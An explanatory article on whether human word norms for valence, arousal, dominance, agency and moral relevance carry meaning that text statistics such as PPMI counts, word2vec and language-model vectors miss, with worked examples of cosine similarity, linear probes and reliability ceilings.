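# Do human word ratings of affect, agency and morality capture meaning that text statistics miss?

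## What are word norms, and what are text statistics?

A word norm is the average of many people's ratings of a word on one property, such as how pleasant it is. Psychologists have collected norms for tens of thousands of English words and use them to choose words for experiments on memory and reading, to study emotion, and to estimate the mood of a text from its words. Text statistics are the other large source of numbers about word meaning, and they require no human ratings. A computer program processes a large amount of text, records or predicts which words appear near each other, and produces a list of numbers for each word.

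The two kinds of data should overlap. People who rate *funeral* as unpleasant learned the word partly from hearing and reading it in use, and a program can count the same usage. The question is whether the ratings contain any information about meaning that text does not.

### How a norm is made

In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) had people rate words on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and dominance (how much control or power it conveys). They collected the ratings over eleven weeks in the spring of 2012 from US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each participant rated about 350 words on a single property, which took about 14 minutes and earned 75 cents.

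Participants were asked to rate how they felt while reading each word on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. The ends of the scale were happy and unhappy for valence, excited and calm for arousal, and controlled and in control for dominance. Participants were told to work fast and give their "first and immediate reaction". Every list opened with ten words that spanned the range, to familiarize participants with the extremes. For valence, these ran from *jail* (average 1.91) through *hat* (5.69) to *free* (8.25).

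That produced 1,085,998 ratings. The researchers dropped participants who gave every word the same number or who rated fewer than 100 words. About 9% of the ratings came from people who seemed to use the scale backwards, rating words like *jail* as very happy. The researchers assumed these people had misread the scale, so they reversed those answers. They also removed any remaining set of answers that barely correlated with the average, and reversed the valence and arousal scales so that a high number means happy or excited. Ratings from 1,827 people remained. On each property, more than 87% of the words had between 18 and 30 ratings. A word's norm for a property is the mean of its ratings. These cleaning rules favour consensus, because the answers of someone with unusual feelings about words look much like those of someone who misread the instructions.

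Other norms are collected in the same way, but with different raters, scales or properties. *Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018) uses Dutch norms for the same three properties, with 64 people rating each word on a seven-point scale. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) describes several more. For socialness, or how far a word's meaning concerns people, roles, institutions or interaction, 605 people rated 8,387 words from 1 to 7, with at least 25 ratings per word. For moral relevance, 328 people rated how strongly they agreed that morality was central to each of 750 nouns.

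For one large set of valence norms, raters saw four words at a time and picked the most and the least positive, instead of rating each word on a numerical scale. A word's score is the share of times raters chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as least positive. Researchers disagree about what some word-rating scales measure, and raters agree much more on some properties than on others.

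### Where the scales came from

Valence, arousal and dominance come from the semantic differential, a rating method that the psychologists Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum set out in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). Participants rate a concept on many scales, each running between two opposite adjectives, such as *clean* and *dirty* or *brave* and *cowardly*. The scales typically have seven points, with neutral in the middle. In one of the founding studies, 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 such scales (described in Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, *Ousiometrics*, 2026).

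Osgood and his co-authors then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding scales that rise and fall together. If people mostly rate the same concepts as good, clean and pleasant, one number can summarise all three ratings. The researchers repeatedly found three underlying dimensions, which they named evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Fennell and Baddeley (2013), in *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential*, put their combined share at about half of the variation in the ratings. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues give ranges that add up to just under half at most: 16 to 34% for evaluation, 7 to 8% for potency and 5 to 6% for activity. On those figures, evaluation accounts for far more of the variation than either of the other two.

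Osgood's participants never rated "potency" directly. The dimension emerged from analysis of their ratings. Later researchers took the three dimensions as given and asked people to rate words on them directly, a shortcut that Dodds and colleagues criticise. The psychologists Mehrabian and Russell recast evaluation, activity and potency as three emotional responses: pleasure (which most later work calls valence), arousal and dominance. In 1999, Bradley and Lang used these to rate 1,034 words in their Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW). For more than a decade, nearly all research on the emotional side of words relied on ANEW or its translations.

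A thousand words are enough for an experiment that compares a few dozen pleasant words with a few dozen unpleasant ones, but too few for statistical models of thousands of words at once, so Warriner and colleagues extended the list. They kept 1,029 of the ANEW words and added others, mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives that are frequent in film and television subtitles and that at least 70% of people in an earlier study knew. The extended list has 13,915 words in their dictionary forms, so *sing* also represents *sang* and *sung*.

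By then psychologists had norms for dozens of other properties, scattered over many journals. For *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) screened 3,056 articles for these norms and merged the results with two existing collections. Their database, psychNorms, holds 292 norms in 27 categories. They cover valence, arousal, dominance, goals and needs, bodily action, and social and moral relevance, among other properties. A few categories, such as how often a word occurs or how quickly people recognise it on a screen, are not ratings.

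Osgood's method also made it possible to treat a word as a point in three-dimensional space, with its scores on three scales as the coordinates. *Courageous* scores 8.0 for valence, 5.5 for arousal and 7.4 for dominance, and *heartbreak* scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat this as the first expression of the idea that a vector, or list of numbers, can represent a word's meaning. Text vectors use the same idea, but their numbers come from text statistics instead of human ratings.

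### Counting neighbours

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. For example, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both occur near *eye* and *examined*. People use this pattern without noticing. A reader who sees the unknown word *ongchoi* appear in sentences about garlic, rice and salty leaves, as *spinach* and *chard* also do, will guess that it is a leafy green.

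The simplest way to make a computer do this is to count. Choose a window, say four words to either side, go through a corpus (a large body of text), and record how often each word falls inside the window of each other word. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia for four words, of which five columns are enough here:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
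| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is already a vector for its word. A real table would have one column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most entries would be zero.

Raw counts have a defect: common words co-occur with everything. The usual correction is to ask how much more often two words meet than they would by chance. Positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI, does this for a word *w* and a context word *c*:

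$$\text{PPMI}(w,c)=\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}\right)$$

Here *P(w,c)* is the share of all counts in the cell for that pair, and *P(w)* and *P(c)* are the shares in the word's row and the context word's column. If the small table were the whole corpus, there would be 11,716 counts in total, with 486 in the row for *cherry* and 512 in the column for *pie*. By chance, we would expect 486 × 512 / 11,716, or about 21, in the cell for *cherry* and *pie*. The real count is 442, which is 20.8 times as many, so their PPMI is the base-2 logarithm of 20.8, or 4.4. *Information* and *data* occur together 3,982 times, nine times as often as *cherry* and *pie*, but both are so frequent in this table that we would expect about 3,730 by chance. Their PPMI is only 0.09.

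*Digital* and *pie* occur together less often than chance predicts, so the logarithm is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. The formula discards negative values because they are hard to estimate. If two words each make up one millionth of a text, chance predicts that they occur together about once in a million million, and Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing* that nobody can reliably estimate whether the true rate is lower.

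To compare two words, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of their vectors. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths (a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when no entry is above zero in both. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of overall size, which is useful because *cherry* has six times as many counts as *strawberry*. On the raw counts above, the cosine is 0.97 for *cherry* and *strawberry* and 0.02 for *cherry* and *digital*.

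### Compressing the counts, and predicting instead

A vector with 50,000 entries, nearly all zero, is awkward to use and misses indirect similarity, where two words share no neighbours but have neighbours that resemble each other. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), from the 1990s, addresses this by compressing a table of counts that records which words occur in which paragraphs. It uses singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, to find the few hundred dimensions that best reconstruct the full table. Each word gets a short vector, typically of 300 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own.

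Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, reaches a similar result without building the table. In its best-known version, a small neural network predicts each word's neighbours in the text from the word itself. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the word's vector slightly to improve later ones. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, so the vectors closest to *sweet* include those for *honey*, *candy* and *chocolate*. GloVe and fastText, two later systems often compared with norms, also give each word one fixed vector.

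A single fixed vector represents a word like *mouse* only crudely, because it has to cover both the rodent and the computer device. Large language models represent *mouse* differently after "the cat chased the" than after "click with the". Developers train these models to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a new vector for the token that depends on the earlier tokens.

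This makes comparison with norms less direct, because a norm has one value per word. A researcher has to pick a layer and decide whether to present the word alone or average its vectors over many sentences. Researchers can also give the model the instructions that human raters received and prompt it for a rating, which was not possible with word2vec.

### Free associations

A third kind of data comes from people but contains no ratings. In a free-association task, participants see a cue word and write the other words that come to mind. For the Dutch data that Vankrunkelsven and colleagues used, more than 70,000 people gave their first three responses to cues from a list of over 12,000, and at least 100 people responded to each cue. The largest collection, Small World of Words, has about 3.6 million responses to a similar number of English cues.

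Researchers build association vectors the same way as text vectors, but from people's responses instead of text. They make a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response, count how often people gave each response to each cue, weight the counts with PPMI, and often compress the result as LSA does.

That difference is larger than one might expect. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues cite a test of how well various text models of the time predicted people's associations, in which the highest correlation was 0.27. They suggest that because people write to communicate, text offers only indirect clues to how words are connected in the mind. People doing a free-association task aren't asked how pleasant a word is, so if association vectors carry valence, it is because valence affects which words come to mind. But the researchers acknowledge that associating and rating may draw on some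 of the same mental processes, since in both tasks a person reacts to a single word with no sentence around it. That overlap could partly explain a good match between the two.

### From a vector to a rating

None of the 300 numbers in a text vector is labelled "valence", so researchers fit a linear probe to test whether valence can be predicted from them. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a word's rating. Researchers fit the weights using words with known ratings, then test the probe on other words. Hussain and colleagues, for instance, divide the words into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They also penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting quirks of individual words. Researchers limit the probe to a weighted sum because a more flexible method might construct patterns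 that are not plainly present in the vectors.

The older alternative, which uses no weights, predicts a word's rating by averaging the ratings of its nearest neighbours, the words with the highest cosine similarity to it.

R², or variance explained, measures how good the predictions are. If three words have ratings of 2, 5 and 8, guessing their average, 5, for each word gives errors of 3, 0 and 3, for a total squared error of 18. A probe that predicts 3, 5 and 7 has a total squared error of 2. That is a reduction of 16 out of 18, so R² is 0.89. A perfect predictor scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average on new words scores below 0. Many studies instead report the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring the correlation gives a rough equivalent of R², so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variance.

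Suppose a probe on text vectors reaches an R² of 0.7 for some property. The remaining 30% of the variance in ratings would include any meaning that text misses, but it would also include noise in the average of twenty people's snap judgements and any information in the vectors that a weighted sum cannot extract.

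## What do ratings of affect, agency and morality measure?

Two norms can share a name but measure different things. To collect dominance ratings, some researchers asked people how much in control a word made them feel, while others asked how powerful the word's meaning is. The two sets of averages barely agree. If a probe on text vectors predicts dominance badly, the cause could be the text, noisy ratings or an ambiguous question, so the wording of the instructions matters.

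### Valence and arousal

Warriner and colleagues asked participants to report their own feelings. For valence, the happy end of the scale also covered feeling pleased, satisfied or hopeful, and the unhappy end covered feeling annoyed, melancholic or bored. *Happiness* averaged 8.48 and *murder* 1.48. For arousal, one end covered feeling stimulated, frenzied or wide-awake, and the other covered feeling relaxed, sluggish or sleepy. *Insanity* averaged 7.79, *librarian* 1.75 and *grain* 1.60.

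Arousal ratings do not separate good excitement from bad. *Lover* (7.45) and *terrorism* (7.42) have almost the same score. Very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a plot of arousal against valence is U-shaped. The ordinary correlation measures only the straight-line part of this relationship. It is −0.19 in these norms and accounts for about 3% of the variance, while a curve accounts for 14%.

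Dodds and colleagues object that the words describing the ends of these scales are too broad. Boredom is at the unpleasant end of valence, but it also involves low arousal. Calm and sluggish are both at the low end of arousal, but most people would rather be calm than sluggish. Raters have to choose which part of the description to respond to, and they may choose differently.

Another problem with rating scales is that people use the numbers differently. Two people who feel the same about a word can rate it 7 and 9, some people favour one region of the scale, and the same person's ratings may drift over 350 words. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, avoided this with best-worst scaling, in which raters pick the highest and the lowest of four words. If someone picks A as highest and D as lowest, that orders every pair except B and C, or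 five of the six. Each of the 20,007 words appeared in eight sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so each word was judged at least 48 times. The resulting norms are called NRC VAD, after the National Research Council Canada and the three dimensions. On their scale from 0 to 1, *love* and *happy* score 1 for valence and *toxic* scores 0.008. For arousal, *abduction* scores 0.990 and *siesta* 0.046.

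Mohammad changed the question as well as the format, asking raters to choose the word most "associated with" happiness or arousal instead of reporting how they felt. Someone can read *abduction* without feeling at all nervous and still know that abductions are frightening. Across the 13,915 words that both norms cover, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.81 for valence and 0.62 for arousal.

The second version relied even less on raters' private feelings. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, added about 25,000 words and 10,000 common phrases, for a total of 55,001 entries. This time he used a rating scale from −3 (very negative feelings) to 3 (very positive feelings) and gathered about eight ratings per entry. The questionnaire included the line "Select the options that most English speakers will agree with", and raters could look up words they were unsure of. The scores are therefore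 closer to estimates of public opinion about a word than to reports of how it affects a reader. Text should predict public opinion more easily than private feeling, since writers rely on associations they share with their readers.

Mohammad merged the old scores, which came from comparisons, with the new ones, which came from a scale, in a single list. Dodds and colleagues decline to use this second version because it mixes the two methods.

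### Whose control?

Warriner and colleagues define dominance as the degree of control that a stimulus exerts, and elsewhere in the paper as the strength or weakness of what a word denotes. But they asked participants to rate how controlled or in control they themselves felt. The low end of the scale covered feeling influenced, cared-for, awed or guided, and the high end covered feeling influential, important or autonomous.

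A participant who follows these instructions for *tornado* imagines facing one, notices a feeling of helplessness and picks a low number. The stronger the imagined tornado, the lower the rating. Ratings of similar words fit this reading. *Earthquake* averaged 2.14, close to the bottom of the whole list, along with *dementia* (1.68) and *uncontrollable* (2.18). At the top are *self* and *incredible* (both 7.74) and *smile* (7.72). *Smile* is rated above *earthquake* because people feel more in control when they think of a smile, even though an earthquake is more powerful.

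Suppose one of Mohammad's raters sees *tornado*, *petal*, *clerk* and *sofa*, and has to choose the one most associated with being dominant, powerful, influential or in control of the situation. *Tornado* is the obvious choice, and it will score high if raters choose it in most of its comparisons. A careful rater might hesitate, because a storm is powerful but not in control of anything. Mohammad's highest-scoring words, *powerful*, *leadership* and *success*, suggest both power and control, and his lowest, *weak*, *frail* and *empty*, suggest neither. But Dodds and colleagues, who plotted the NRC VAD scores, found *dictator* and *weaponry* towards the dominant end, and few readers feel in control when they think of either. The definition on the lexicon's web page, *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018), doesn't settle whether dominance means power or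 control, because it includes both being powerful rather than weak and having full control rather than none.

The correlation between the two English dominance norms is 0.33, so they share only about a tenth of their variance. Unreliable raters can't be the main reason, because Warriner and colleagues found that their dominance ratings correlated well with earlier norms that used much the same question. The correlation was 0.80 with the original ANEW list, 0.83 with its Spanish version and 0.77 with its Portuguese version. Although those comparisons cover only about a thousand words each, translating the words affected the ratings far less than changing the question did.

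Mohammad suspects instead that the raters in the older study did not properly understand how dominance differs from valence. When Warriner and colleagues cleaned their data, they kept 95% of the valence ratings but only 74% of the dominance ratings, which suggests that many people did find the dominance scale confusing. But confusion alone would not reproduce the ANEW scores so well, so if the raters misunderstood the scale, they misunderstood it in the same way as ANEW's raters had.

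### Is dominance separate from valence?

Osgood's three dimensions were supposed to be independent, but in Warriner and colleagues' norms, dominance and valence correlate at 0.72. The researchers doubted that a dimension so close to valence deserved separate treatment, and left it to later work to show that dominance explains anything valence does not. The overlap is easy to understand under their instructions, since people generally feel helpless when they think of diseases and capable when they think of success. Their dominance norm therefore resembles their valence norm much more than it resembles Mohammad's dominance norm.

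In NRC VAD the correlation between dominance and valence falls to 0.49. Mohammad calls the two dimensions only slightly correlated, but Dodds and colleagues reject that description. They argue that the overlap is a real feature of word meaning, and that the difficulty comes from the shortcut of having people rate the three dimensions directly. When they reanalysed the NRC VAD scores for independent dimensions, they found power (weak or powerful), danger (safe or dangerous) and structure (structured or unstructured). In this analysis, goodness is a combination of power and danger rather than a basic dimension.

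*The Madrid Affective Database for Spanish (MADS)* (Hinojosa, Rincón-Pérez and colleagues, 2016) reports dominance ratings for 875 Spanish words. Participants followed instructions adapted from ANEW and used a picture scale on which a small figure grows into a very large one. Dominance had a linear correlation of only 0.03 with valence, but the relationship was U-shaped, with both very pleasant and very unpleasant words scoring high on dominance. When the researchers fitted a curve, valence accounted for 27% of the variance in dominance. Dominance rose steadily with arousal, with a correlation of 0.65.

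Hinojosa and colleagues conclude that people feel more in control of intense concepts, good or bad. But they also found a correlation of 0.36 between a word's dominance and how much fear it conveys, and people rarely feel in control of what frightens them. A simpler explanation is that many participants saw the growing figure and rated how powerful the thing named was, which is what Mohammad's raters did. If so, raters given the same instructions can rate either their own sense of control or the power of the thing.

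Some researchers have tried to stop raters from judging only whether a word is good or bad. Imbir (2014), in *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)*, gave participants examples of both pleasant and unpleasant states for most of his scales, because people tend to describe any feeling as positive or negative. Excitement, for instance, could be euphoria or rage. His dominance examples are less balanced. They include subordination, intimidation and resignation at the low end, and being important, recognised and decisive at the high end, so a person who rated only pleasantness would still get many of the dominance ratings right. Mohammad (2025) tells raters explicitly that dominance is not about sentiment, and gives a flower petal as an example of something positive but weak and a tyrant as an example of something negative but strong.

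So the power of the thing a word names is at least partly separate from valence. English speakers' ratings of felt control are much less separate from it, so a text vector that predicted valence well would also predict much of felt control.

### Agency

Researchers group several ratings under agency, including dominance and ratings of motivation and action. Binder and colleagues (2016) had people rate about 500 words on 65 properties that they chose to match known systems in the brain. Two of these properties were whether a word refers to something that motivates a person to act and whether it refers to something a person would find hard to live without. Others were about the body, such as whether the word brings to mind actions of the hands, legs or face.

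In social psychology, agency is a judgement about people. Mohammad reviews research in which people judge others on warmth (friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence (including ability, power and assertiveness). Other psychologists use a similar pair, agency and communion. They divide agency into competence and assertiveness, and communion into warmth and morality. Mohammad holds that competence is the same dimension as dominance, and his 2025 instructions list *competent* among the descriptions of high dominance and *incompetent* among those of low dominance.

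An ordinary word can fit one of these senses of agency but not another. *Water* is essential to life but has no competence. *Hammer* brings to mind an action of the hand, but a hammer has no motives. A *tyrant* is dominant and may be incompetent. An *earthquake* is powerful in Mohammad's sense, leaves people feeling powerless in Warriner and colleagues' sense, and has no goals. A finding that text vectors predict "agentic" ratings badly could therefore be about bodily experience, motivation or power, depending on which norms the researchers used.

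### Moral relevance and socialness

The moral relevance ratings of 750 nouns come from Troche, Crutch and Reilly (2017). Kriegmair and Wulff turned the instructions for human raters into prompts for language models. In their wording, raters indicate how strongly they agree that they relate the word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior", from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

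The morality item measures how strongly a word relates to morality, not whether it names something good or bad. *Murder* and *charity* can therefore both score near 7, while words such as *pebble* belong at the low end. The item also mentions rules, which broadens what it measures. A rater who took the wording literally would give *curfew* and *timetable* high scores because both govern people's behaviour, though few people would call a timetable a moral matter.

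A scale from vice to virtue would put *murder* and *charity* at opposite ends, but it would overlap heavily with valence because words for virtues are mostly pleasant and words for vices mostly unpleasant. Ratings of moral relevance are more likely to add information that valence lacks.

Much research on morality in text uses dictionaries instead of ratings. Most of these dictionaries follow moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compared three of them. The largest, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), gives about 3,200 words a weight between 0 and 1 for each foundation. The weight measures how closely a word is tied to a foundation such as care. Like moral relevance, it does not distinguish words for caring from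 words for cruelty. Some researchers make that distinction by splitting each foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as *purity* and *degradation* for sanctity. Nguyen and colleagues merged the two sides and measured only whether a foundation was relevant.

The three dictionaries share few words. Nearly 90% of the words in eMFD appear in neither of the two older dictionaries, which have only 281 words in common, less than half of the smaller one. Some entries also reflect the compilers' assumptions. For example, one dictionary assigns *father* to authority and *mother* to care.

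eMFD has a more basic drawback for a comparison with text vectors. People read about a thousand news articles, mostly on politics, and highlighted the passages that expressed a given foundation, rather than rating words directly. The word weights were derived from those passages, so they combine human judgement with statistics about which words appear near each other in the news. If text vectors predicted these weights well, that would therefore show little about whether text contains what people know about morality.

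Socialness is broader than moral relevance. Diveica, Pexman and Binney (2023) wanted an inclusive definition, so even places, values and ideologies count as social. *Murder* and *charity* should score high on both, since each involves at least two people and has moral content. *Waiter*, *party* and *parliament* should also score high on socialness, though they have no particular moral content. The two properties overlap because most moral questions are about how people treat each other, so a study that finds text vectors weak on one needs to check the other.

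### Noise and the human ceiling

Part of what any probe fails to predict is noise, because another group of raters would give slightly different averages. Reliability measures how closely the two groups' averages would agree, and researchers usually estimate it by splitting the raters at random into two halves, averaging each word's ratings in each half, and correlating the two lists. Each half contains only half of the raters, so its averages are noisier than the full norm. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability *R* of the full norm is

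$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Noise weakens every correlation with the norm. If two measures would correlate at *r*<sub>true</sub> without noise, and their reliabilities are *R*<sub>x</sub> and *R*<sub>y</sub>, then on average

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Warriner and colleagues report a reliability of 0.69 for English arousal ratings. Even a noise-free predictor that tracked the true average exactly, so that *r*<sub>true</sub> and its own reliability were both 1, would correlate with the published ratings at only √0.69, or 0.83. This correlation is the human ceiling. The ceiling for variance explained is its square, 0.69. A probe with an R² of 0.50 on these ratings would therefore explain 72% of the predictable variance. On valence, which has a reliability of 0.91, the same R² would explain only 55% of it.

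Warriner and colleagues do not say whether 0.69 already includes the Spearman–Brown correction. If it is the raw correlation between two halves, the full norm has a reliability of 0.82 and the ceiling rises to 0.90. Their comparisons between groups of raters suggest that 0.69 is already corrected. Arousal ratings correlate at 0.52 between men and women, 0.50 between older and younger people, and 0.47 between more and less educated people. If 0.69 is the corrected value, two random halves would correlate at about 0.53, hardly more than these groups do. If it is the raw value, splitting raters by gender, age or education would have to lower the correlation by a similar large amount each time, although the researchers found very few words on which the groups clearly differ. Valence and dominance show the same pattern.

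The attenuation formula can also be reversed to estimate how well two norms would agree if neither contained noise. The table shows the results for the two English norms, based on the words they share.

| | Reliability, Warriner and colleagues | Reliability, Mohammad (2018 norms) | Correlation between the norms | Correlation corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
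| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Dominance | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

If any of these reliabilities is a raw correlation between halves, the corrected values would be slightly lower. Noise accounts for a fair part of the disagreement on arousal but almost none of it on dominance. This is further evidence that the two groups of raters judged different properties when they rated dominance. Both dominance norms are fairly reliable, so a researcher cannot tell from reliability alone which property a norm measures.

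Average ratings can also be reliable when individuals agree little, because averaging over many people cancels their differences. If the average of 20 raters has a reliability of 0.69, the ratings of two single people correlate at only about 0.10. Dutch arousal ratings have a reliability of 0.97 with 64 raters per word, according to Vankrunkelsven and colleagues. The larger number of raters explains only part of the gap, since 64 raters as inconsistent as the English ones would reach only about 0.88. The Dutch raters must also have agreed more with each other, with a correlation of roughly 0.34 between two single people. A text model that predicts Dutch arousal ratings better than English ones may do so because the Dutch ratings are more reliable.

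The second version of NRC VAD has a reliability of 0.98 for arousal with only about eight ratings per entry, which implies a correlation of 0.86 or more between two single raters. Agreement that close is unusual for reports of private feelings, and might instead come from raters applying a rule they had been taught. Mohammad had answered about 2% of the questions himself in advance. Raters who got one of these wrong were corrected immediately, and he discarded all the answers of anyone who scored below 80% on them. Raters were also asked to choose what most English speakers would say. Both practices push raters towards one conventional answer. The resulting ratings are consistent enough for other measures to correlate with them very highly, but it is less clear that they measure feeling.

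### What the average hides

If half the raters give a word 2 and the other half give it 8, its norm is 5, the same as for a word that everyone finds neutral. Warriner and colleagues found that swear words and sexual terms divide raters more than other words with similar averages do. Part of the reason is that men on average rated taboo words as more pleasant and more exciting than women did. Men also felt happier and more in control when reading the names of weapons, especially firearms.

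Across the whole vocabulary, such differences are small. For most comparisons between men and women, older and younger people, or more and less educated people, fewer than 100 of the 13,915 words differ at the 1% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 139. The differences between men and women are credible because they cluster around sex, violence and taboo. Mohammad reports a similarly small effect in his 2018 data. Pairs of women made the same choice about arousal 44.2% of the time and pairs of men 43.8%, a difference that is statistically significant only because he had more than a million pairs of answers.

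Ratings agree more closely across languages for valence than for arousal. Warriner and colleagues' English valence ratings correlate at 0.92 with Spanish and Portuguese ratings of the translated words and at 0.85 with Dutch ones. For arousal, the correlations are between 0.58 and 0.69, though noise in the English ratings explains some of the drop. Warriner and colleagues' participants also lived in the United States, as did about 95% of the raters for the second version of NRC VAD, whereas English text on the internet comes from all over the world.

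One remedy is to study how much raters disagree. Chan and Tse (2024), in *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words*, collected ratings of more than 25,000 Chinese words and treated the spread of each word's ratings as a property of the word, which they call ambiguity. Most comparisons with text use only each word's mean rating. Calculations of the human ceiling count every departure from that mean as noise, including differences that would reappear with new raters. A text vector could therefore predict the average valence of a word for a firearm exactly without matching how either men or women feel about it.

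## What would it mean for text to miss a dimension of meaning?

Suppose a probe on text vectors predicts valence badly, and neither noisy ratings nor an ambiguous question can explain the failure. A researcher might conclude that text misses valence. That could mean any of five things:

1. The information is not in the text at all, so no method could recover it.
2. The information is in the text, but the algorithm that turns text into vectors discards it.
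3. The vectors contain the information, but it hardly affects which words count as similar.
4. A language model contains the information but reports it badly when someone asks for a rating.
5. A language model reports the information well when asked, but does not use it when nobody asks.

Only the complete absence of a dimension from text would be a limit of text itself. Evidence for any of the other claims is also evidence against complete absence, as long as the vectors or the model came from text alone.

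### Absent from text, or lost by the algorithm

One program could refute the claim that text misses a dimension of meaning, if it learned only from text and predicted people's ratings of new words as accurately as the reliability of those ratings allows. The claim is harder to establish, because a failed probe shows only that one method could not extract the information from one set of vectors.

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019), in *Feature2Vec*, used GloVe vectors to predict the properties that people list for things, such as that a kingfisher has wings. On the same vectors and 141 test words, two versions of an older method recovered 31.7% and 33.0% of a word's listed properties on average, and their new method recovered 35.3%. Because the score depends partly on the method, each one is a lower bound on what the vectors contain.

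Several earlier groups whose work Derby and colleagues review went further and concluded that text does not adequately represent what things look and feel like. Text vectors had predicted that an apple is a fruit more accurately than that it is red or round, plausibly because writers seldom mention what every reader can see. But this evidence came from particular sets of word vectors, and more recent studies disagree. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that text carries a surprising amount of perceptual information. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

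A good case that text misses a dimension of meaning would require evidence that models trained on text predict human ratings of it poorly across different text collections, algorithms and probes, and still do so as the models grow. It would also require evidence that another source of data, such as free associations, predicts the same ratings well. Otherwise, the ratings might depend on something that no representation of meaning would capture. If predictions keep improving as the amount of text grows, the information was in text all along, but sparse.

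Large language models make it harder to test whether text alone can account for human word ratings. As Hussain and colleagues note, developers usually train a model on text first and then fine-tune it on human behaviour, such as people's judgements of its answers. Good ratings from a chatbot are therefore weaker evidence that text suffices than good ratings from a model trained only to predict text. The training text may also include published word ratings, so a model could reproduce those ratings without deriving them from how the words are used.

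A researcher can show that an algorithm discards information by recovering that information from the same text with a different algorithm. For example, a program that counts neighbours within four words records that *low* occurred near *high* in "from low to high" and near *minimal* in "a low, minimal charge". It does not record how each phrase joined the two words, which is how a reader can tell that *low* and *high* are opposites. *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (2024) describes a method from 2003 that used such wording, searching for the patterns "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" to find the true synonyms among words with similar contexts. Few people write "from low to minimal", so two words that often appear together in these patterns are probably not synonyms.

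### The antonym problem

Opposites are difficult for text vectors because they fit into the same sentences. A meal, a film or a decision can be good or bad. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) point out in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* that text vectors tend to retrieve both *conventional* and *informal* as related to *formal*. Ali, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* that the GloVe vectors closest to *small* include those for *tiny* and *little*, but also *large* and *big*. This is a particular problem for valence, because many opposites differ mainly in how pleasant they are.

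It does not follow that the vectors lack the difference. Imagine vectors of only three numbers, in which the first two reflect the topics a word occurs with and the third reflects whether it is pleasant:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| bad | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| excellent | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The cosine similarity of *good* and *bad* is

$$\frac{3\times3+3\times3+0.5\times(-0.5)}{3^2+3^2+0.5^2}=\frac{17.75}{18.25}\approx0.97$$

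The cosine of *good* and *excellent* is only 0.95, lower than that of *good* and *bad*, so the nearest neighbour of *good* is *bad*. A researcher who predicted the valence of *good* from its nearest neighbour would get it badly wrong. A linear probe, however, can ignore the first two numbers. If it multiplies the third by 6 and adds 5, it predicts a valence of 8 for *good* and *excellent* and 2 for *bad*.

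The two methods disagree because cosine uses the whole vector. The third number accounts for 1.4% of the squared length of *good* (0.25 of 18.25), so reversing its sign hardly changes the cosine. If the third number were ten times as large in every vector, the cosine of *good* and *bad* would fall to −0.16. This scaling gives more weight to a difference already in the vectors, without adding information.

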